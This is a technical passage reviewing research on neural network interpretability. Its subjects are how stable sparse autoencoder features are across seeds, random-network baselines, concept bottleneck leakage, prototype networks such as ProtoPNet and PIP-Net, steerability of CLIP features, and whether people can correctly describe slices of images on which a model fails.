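Features can change even if their number stays fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same text, changing only the random seed that sets the starting parameters. They paired the features of two runs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the part of the autoencoder that detects features and the part that rebuilds the embedding.

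For the small model Pythia 160M, only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared between runs, and for Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. The basic autoencoder design was more stable across runs than TopK.

Shared features were easier to explain on average, but some unshared features were also clear. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with an explanation score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who examined only the second run would have had no sign that this readable group was missing.

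This instability may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared only the directions that rebuild the embedding. By this looser test, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none.

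Removing features that almost never recurred did little damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same part of the embedding space in every run. Different runs apparently produced different axes within the same region, much as b and d or u and v can describe the same photos. If so, the region is reproducible, but the individual features that people usually inspect are not.

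Vision models show the same problem. Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders on DINOv2 with different seeds, matched the features of each pair of runs, and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched features. They also proposed a more stable design, the archetypal autoencoder.

| Method | Variance of the embeddings explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Basic autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.71 |
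| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

In a standard autoencoder, a feature can point in any direction. The archetypal design builds each direction from real embeddings:

D = WC + Λ

C contains 32,000 k-means centres of the embeddings. The weights in each row of W are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of those centres. Λ allows small departures from that average. For example, a feature could point to a mixture of the noon and sunset beaches, but it could not point somewhere far from all the photos.

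The design removes most of the instability, and reconstruction is almost as good. But part of the agreement between runs may come from how they are initialized. In the published pseudocode, W starts by assigning one centre to each feature, so runs that use the same C begin with the same directions. A method can also be perfectly stable and still produce an unhelpful grouping, such as sorting photos by file size.

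Fel and colleagues therefore tested whether the features recovered known objects. They made twelve sets of collages, each collage showing four objects from a list of 9 to 20 objects, and checked whether some feature was active exactly when a given object appeared. With DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal design and 81% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score 56% with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the TopK result is weak and the archetypal one is much better. But the researchers chose in advance what counted as an object and set the number of features to match, and nobody knows the right number for ordinary photos.

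### Keeping several levels

If both coarse and fine features are valid, an autoencoder could keep both and record how they relate. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six autoencoder designs on the image embeddings of CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. For most designs, they linked a general "parent" feature to a more specific "child" if the parent was usually active when the child was. A child could have several parents, so photo 4 could belong under both "beach" and "dog", which a tree doesn't allow.

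Even in an ordinary TopK autoencoder trained on CLIP, about a third of the features fitted into a hierarchy, and child features were usually more specific than their parents. Only one design, which trains the same features at several levels of sparsity, regularly produced hierarchies with more than two levels. Another design imposed a hierarchy during training, but its child features were generally no more specific than their parents.

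Activation strengths often conflicted with the hierarchy too. A photo of a tennis racket should strongly activate both "tennis" and "tennis racket", but in a milder form of absorption, strong activation of a child tended to weaken its parent's activation.

The size and shape of the hierarchies hardly changed across three random seeds. For TopK on CLIP, the hierarchy had 2,120 features, give or take 42. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the structures don't depend much on the training run. Similar counts are weak evidence for this, since two runs could produce the same number of features but with different meanings.

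One hierarchy from CLIP placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP learned from captions, and the shared word explains this group better than anything in the pictures does. A person might accept the group after hearing its name, but someone grouping the photos by appearance would not have produced it. The study measured the hierarchies automatically and did not test whether people would agree with them.

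### Readable groups without learning

A readable group may not depend on anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random ones, then trained sparse autoencoders on the random networks' activations. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

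The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the trained network had a clearer advantage in smaller models. When the researchers instead replaced the input words with fresh random noise each time, the scores fell close to chance. The readable features therefore required structure in the input but not a trained network.

Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose each input x combines a few features z, such as "mostly blue" or "striped", so that x = Dz. A layer with random parameters W produces

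Wx = (WD)z

Each feature now has a different direction, but the same inputs still activate it. An autoencoder may therefore recover a readable group of blue photos from an untrained network. The argument is less exact for real networks because they also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks could preserve or even strengthen such structure. This explanation fits Caron and colleagues' finding that the output of an untrained image network still helped a classifier recognise photos.

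In the trained language models, features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, which suggests more abstract meanings. In the random networks, features in later layers still mostly responded to one word or a few. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained networks.

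In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but left the trained language model unchanged. In their main comparison, the random baseline scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, where guessing would give 0.50. The table shows other results for one autoencoder design on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probe predicts a property of the text from a single feature, and the editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact without altering others.

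| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of a one-feature probe | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version in the second row, which has the interpretability score of 0.87, is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, but it could reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one. Training could change the detectors, which decide which inputs belong to a group, without restriction.

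Only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability when the detectors were fixed at random. So learning makes groups more readable, but a nearly perfect average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The same caution applies to image features, although there is little direct evidence. In a small visual check on CLIP, Korznikov and colleagues found clearer themes in some trained features than in random ones, but many others were ambiguous. However, Klotz and colleagues' two label-based metrics reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from random ones on images.

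Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data generated from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common. So even if a collection of photos has one true set of features, a good reconstruction is poor evidence that a method has found it.

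### Stating the criterion in words

Another approach is to let the user choose the criterion, as Kwon and colleagues do in *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (2023). The user gives a criterion, such as "location" or "mood", and a number of groups. A model that handles both images and text describes each photo in terms of that criterion. A language model then condenses the descriptions into the requested number of category names and assigns every photo to one of them. The user can regroup the same collection by changing the criterion.

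Naming the criterion makes disagreements easier to settle. If the criterion is place, putting photo 4 with the other dogs is an error, whereas in an unnamed cluster it might be sensible. But the groups depend on what the models can describe, so the method is poorly suited to visual groups that people recognise but can't name. Because the models are trained on human language, the method shows how photos can be sorted by a human criterion, but gives no direct evidence about the groups in a network trained on images alone.

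Even after choosing a criterion such as place, the user has to decide how many groups to ask for. Grouping by place could produce beach, street and home, or just outdoors and indoors.

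## Whether the groups explain what the model does

Suppose someone inspects a cluster, names it "wolf" and finds that nearly all of its photos show wolves. The name correctly describes how the model has sorted the photos. But it explains a decision only if the model puts photos in the cluster because they show wolves, and if its decisions depend on the cluster.

### A "wolf" group that follows snow

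A photo collection might contain 100 wolves, 90 of them on snow, and 100 huskies, five of them on snow. If a model puts every photo with snow on the ground into one group, that group has 95 members, 90 of them wolves, and an F1 score of 0.92 for the label "wolf". Someone who looks at ten random members has a 57% chance of seeing only wolves, and will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model recognises wolves.

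Looking at more wolves on snow would not help, because a wolf rule and a snow rule both put them in the group. The rules disagree about only 15 photos: the ten wolves on grass and the five huskies on snow. A person who inspects the group never sees the wolves on grass, because they are outside it, and the huskies look like ordinary mistakes.

A single feature can be similarly ambiguous. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a CLIP feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or mainly to its fur. They crop the same photo twice, one patch apart, and measure how far the feature's activation moves within the area that both crops share. Features tied to a local detail tend to stay in place, while those that depend on the wider scene tend to shift. This helps distinguish a feature for fur from one for the whole dog, but it would not distinguish a feature for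 fur from one for another local detail.

### What would count as a pass

A good explanation should pass two tests. One is a prediction test, in which people study the groups and then predict the model's decisions on new photos, including photos for which plausible rules lead to different predictions. For example, someone who believes the wolf rule will wrongly predict the model's decision on a photo of a husky on snow.

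In an intervention test, people predict how the output will change when an experimenter changes the group. The experimenter can replace the snow in a photo with grass, or switch off the group's signal inside the network. The output should change as predicted, and equally large changes to unrelated signals should have much less effect. A random baseline is important because a partly random autoencoder did as well as a trained one in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test.

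Many experiments check only part of this chain. Klotz and colleagues' TAPAScore, for example, measures whether an edit to a photo changes a feature, but not whether the feature changes a decision. Li and colleagues intervened inside DINOv2 by shuffling its object signal, but they didn't shuffle another component of the same size for comparison.

### Bottlenecks and features extracted afterwards

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network turns a photo into scores for concepts such as "snow" and "pointed ears", and a simple second part computes the decision from those scores alone. A person can set the snow score to zero and see whether the model's answer changes from "wolf" to "husky".

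When researchers extract clusters or sparse features from a trained model, its classifier still uses the full embedding, so the groups may leave out the information that determined a given prediction.

Some models described as bottlenecks also let information reach the output without passing through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls these routes bypasses and side channels, and notes that forcing the models to use the concepts alone can make them much less accurate. When it does, the designer has to choose between accuracy and a complete explanation.

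### How a concept score can carry hidden information

Even a bottleneck without a bypass can mislead people if its scores are continuous. Suppose one concept is "thick coat", which both wolves and huskies have. The network gives every wolf a score of 0.9 and every husky 0.7. Anyone who counts scores above 0.5 as "yes" will find the concept correct for every animal. But the second part of the model can call everything above 0.8 a wolf and be right every time. The explanation "wolf, because of its thick coat" then doesn't show why the model chose wolf over husky, since both have thick coats.

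Researchers call this leakage. In symbols, a concept's score Ĉ leaks information about the decision label Y if

I(Ĉ, Y) > I(C, Y)

where C is the concept's true value and I is mutual information. With equal numbers of wolves and huskies, the true value carries 0 bits about the label and the score carries 1 bit. Scores can also leak information about other concepts, for instance if the exact "thick coat" score reveals whether there is snow.

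Rounding both scores to 1 removes the leak in this example. But ten yes/no codes still have 1,024 combinations, which a network could use to mark species in ways unrelated to the codes' names. Rounding also doesn't ensure that a code matches its name. A code could be 1 for snow and 0 otherwise, and the model could base every decision on it, while people called it "wolf". Human labels for the concept would help expose the error, but a cluster learned without labels has none to check against.

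Accuracy does not show how much a model leaks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of bottlenecks that score similarly on both concepts and decisions but leak different amounts. Researchers therefore need to test for leakage separately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains a simple classifier on only the concepts least related to the decision. If the classifier does better with the predicted concepts than with their true values, the predictions must contain extra information.

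Another test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), gives each training photo the concept labels of another photo and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the photo or its class, so high accuracy would suggest leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a bottleneck that learns without concept labels leaked strongly through its continuous scores. Self-supervised groups might leak too, since they also lack concept labels.

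A model can have a low leakage score because its decisions do not depend on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck had a concept-to-label leakage of 0.052, while a model called ECBM had only 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Prototype networks and the similarity people see

A prototype network justifies its decision by matching parts of a new photo to patches from training photos. It might classify a bird by displaying its head beside a similar head from a known species. The match depends on the distance d between two patch embeddings. In ProtoPNet, a widely used design, the similarity score is

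s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

where ε is a small constant. The score rises as the embeddings get closer, whether or not the patches look alike to a person.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether people would agree with ProtoPNet's matches. They added noise to bird photos, changing each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels, which is too little for people to notice. They designed the noise to make the network match a prototype to a chosen wrong place, such as a head prototype to the bird's stomach, while still naming the right species. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photos. At least one prototype moved to the chosen place in 99.5% of the photos for one network and 93.0% for another.

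Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary photos by about 20 percentage points. Ordinary photos don't contain noise designed to fool a network, so this experiment shows that the matches can fail but doesn't show that they usually do.

Their second experiment used a more realistic problem, JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photos of 100 of the 200 bird species and trained three new networks. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photos with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% when none of the test photos had the extra compression. If both halves of the species were equally easy to begin with, the networks recognised only about 10% to 20% of these test photos for the species whose training photos had been compressed.

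The networks had learned to use the compression much as the model in the wolf example used snow. But their explanations still showed patches of birds, and a viewer could not tell from those patches that the compression mattered. Randomly compressing training photos of all species largely removed the drop in accuracy, though some odd changes in similarity remained.

### PIP-Net's answer

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the mismatch to class labels. If a class contains every picture with a sun or a dog, a network that only has to recognise the class can use one prototype for both, although they look nothing alike. PIP-Net therefore first learns its prototypes without class labels, by matching altered copies of the same photo.

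For each patch, the network divides a total of 1 among the prototypes. The loss is −log(z′ · z″), averaged over patches, where z′ and z″ are the resulting lists for the same patch in two copies. Two lists of (0.9, 0.1) give a loss of 0.20, and two lists of (1, 0) give zero, so training favours assigning each patch to a single prototype. A second term prevents collapse by rewarding the network for using every prototype at least once in each batch.

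The network then trains on class labels too. For each prototype, it keeps the highest value in the photo, multiplies it by a non-negative weight, and adds up the results for each class. A typical bird prediction uses about four prototypes for the winning species, few enough for a person to check.

Nauta and colleagues measured purity by checking whether the ten best patches for a prototype contained the same labelled bird part.

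| Type of network | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net before class labels | PIP-Net after class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| ConvNeXt (a newer design) | – | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The final prototypes are much purer than ProtoPNet's, but self-supervision doesn't account for all of the improvement. With a ResNet, the prototypes were less pure than ProtoPNet's until PIP-Net trained on class labels, and much of the best result comes from the newer network. The bottleneck lowered accuracy on PartImageNet, a collection of 158 everyday categories, where PIP-Net reached 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%.

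Purity identifies the body part but not which of its properties the network uses. A person looking at a patch of a blue head can't tell whether the network needs the blue, the shape or both. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025), in *LucidPPN*, shifted the hues of bird photos while keeping their brightness, and PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. Their network, LucidPPN, processes colour separately from shape and texture, and its accuracy fell less, from 81.9% to 71.7%.

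They also showed participants a bird and the prototypes for the model's two most likely species, and asked which species the model would choose. Thirty people per method answered ten questions each. They were right 60.0% of the time for PIP-Net and 67.9% for LucidPPN, where guessing would give 50%. If people guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer in only 20% and 36% of cases.

Even these figures may overstate how well people understood the models, because the study used photos that the models had classified correctly, and people could succeed by matching the bird to the right species. A version of LucidPPN that did not separate colour scored 69.9%, so the improvement over PIP-Net probably came from showing the same body parts for both species. In another task, people judged how much colour mattered to LucidPPN's decisions. They were right 49.5% of the time from the pictures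 alone and 60.9% with numerical scores for colour and shape.

### Clear features that do not control the output

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that are easy to name also control what a model does. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on CLIP and named each feature after the concept whose CLIP scores best matched its activations. They used the strength of the match as an automatic measure of the feature's clarity.

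To measure control, or "steerability", they used LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, set one feature to a very high value and asked for a one-word description. Turning up a feature named "bread" produced "bread", but turning up "playing" produced "bubble".

| | Above-average control | Below-average control |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average clarity | 18.8% | 19.9% |
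| Below-average clarity | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Control was above average for 49% of the clearer features and 41% of the less clear ones, so clarity was a weak guide to what a feature does. The headline figure of 18.8% for features that are both clear and effective depends on the cut-off. It rises to 29.1% if a feature only has to beat the average unit of the original CLIP model on control. Control also depends on the system that uses the features. Across 1,329 concepts, control scores for LLaVA and for an image generator had a correlation of only 0.06.

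Kulkarni and colleagues then discarded more than half of the features and added about 2,000 trained to match concepts a user had chosen. Average clarity rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and average control from 0.198 to 0.261. Most of the gain came from discarding features, since the old ones that remained averaged 0.238 for clarity and 0.263 for control. The new features averaged higher for clarity, at 0.323, but lower for control, at 0.231. The method still helps users who need a particular concept, because the original autoencoder lacked 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet.

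### The part of the embedding that features leave out

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the embedding it describes:

x = x̂ + e

Here x̂ is the rebuilt embedding and e is the remainder, which no feature explains. In the earlier example with one active feature, photo 4 had the embedding (1.5, 1) and the rebuilt embedding (1.5, 0). The remainder, (0, 1), represents the dog. If a classifier uses the full embedding to answer "dog", the active feature, "beach", does not explain the answer.

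Giving the model x̂ instead of x is one way to estimate how much the remainder matters. With rebuilt embeddings, Kulkarni and colleagues' CLIP model classified ImageNet photos with 74.1% accuracy, or 73.8% when the embeddings came from their modified autoencoder. Radford and colleagues had reported 76.2% for this CLIP model, so the loss is about two percentage points if the two tests were set up alike. When Kulkarni and colleagues chose which features to discard by control alone, accuracy fell to 71.0%.

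A model's decisions can change on many photos even when its accuracy drops only slightly. For example, two versions can each be right on 74% of photos but wrong on different ones. Counting how often the decision changes would be a better test of faithfulness than comparing accuracy.

The features that people can name may be the less important ones. When Kulkarni and colleagues switched off one feature at a time, the reconstruction error rose about three to eleven times as much for the less clear groups as for the clearer ones. Someone who looked only at the clear features would miss much of what the autoencoder preserves.

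### Seeing what a feature changes

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, altered a feature in a photo's patch embeddings and used another network to convert the result back into an image. The photos that most strongly activated one feature showed flying birds with pale tails, so the feature could have represented the tail's colour, its pose or flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents colour.

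The edit has to leave the remainder alone. If z is the feature's activation, w its direction and γ the factor by which the experimenter multiplies it, the new embedding is

x′ = x + (γ − 1)zw

Doubling the beach feature in photo 4's embedding gives (1.5, 1) + 1.5 × (1, 0) = (3, 1), which keeps the dog. Doubling it in the rebuilt embedding would give (3, 0), so the decoded image would lose the dog, and a viewer might wrongly attribute the loss to the beach feature.

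Gu and colleagues tested the pictures with a language model in place of people. For each of 1,000 features, the language model saw five pairs of similar photos and had to pick which photo in each pair activated the feature more strongly. On bird photos with DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing strongly activating examples, 73.0% with weakly activating examples added, and 74.8% with the edited pictures as well. Adding the edited pictures to both kinds of examples raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, usually by one or two percentage points. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%.

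These predictions are about a feature's activation, not a decision. Intervening on a patch feature moved it in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, compared with 87.0% for features of the whole image. The network that generates the images may also add unrelated changes, so a person can't treat every visible difference as part of the feature's meaning.

### Using groups to find a model's failures

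Developers also use groups to find where a model makes mistakes. Slice discovery algorithms look for "slices", groups of similar images on which a model often fails. A person then describes what the images have in common, for example "stop signs in snow", and the developer might collect more such photos. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether these descriptions were correct.

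Johnson and colleagues trained a model to detect objects in COCO photos and studied five kinds of object, including trains and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote one hypothesis per group. The groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's errors. The researchers then collected other photos that fitted the description in each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

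| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. For the two algorithms combined, 61% of people's hypotheses were correct.

Hypotheses about coherent groups were correct about as often as hypotheses overall. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a person's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time. People also interpreted the groups differently. Three people saw each group, and at least one disagreed with the others for 75% of the groups. All three disagreed for 30%.

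Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people by selecting errors. Suppose a model detects 70% of all trains and 70% of trains at night. It misses 30 of every 100 trains at night, and an algorithm can show 20 of those as a group. The group is coherent, and a person will naturally conclude that the model has trouble with trains at night, although it detects them as often as other trains.

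The study was small and covered one model. A stricter or looser definition of "correct" would change the percentages, but Domino came first and random errors last under every definition that Johnson and colleagues tried. Several participants asked to see the model's results on more images than the 20 in each group. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should also search for images that contradict a person's hypothesis. For the "wolf" group, such a tool would show wolves on grass and huskies on snow.
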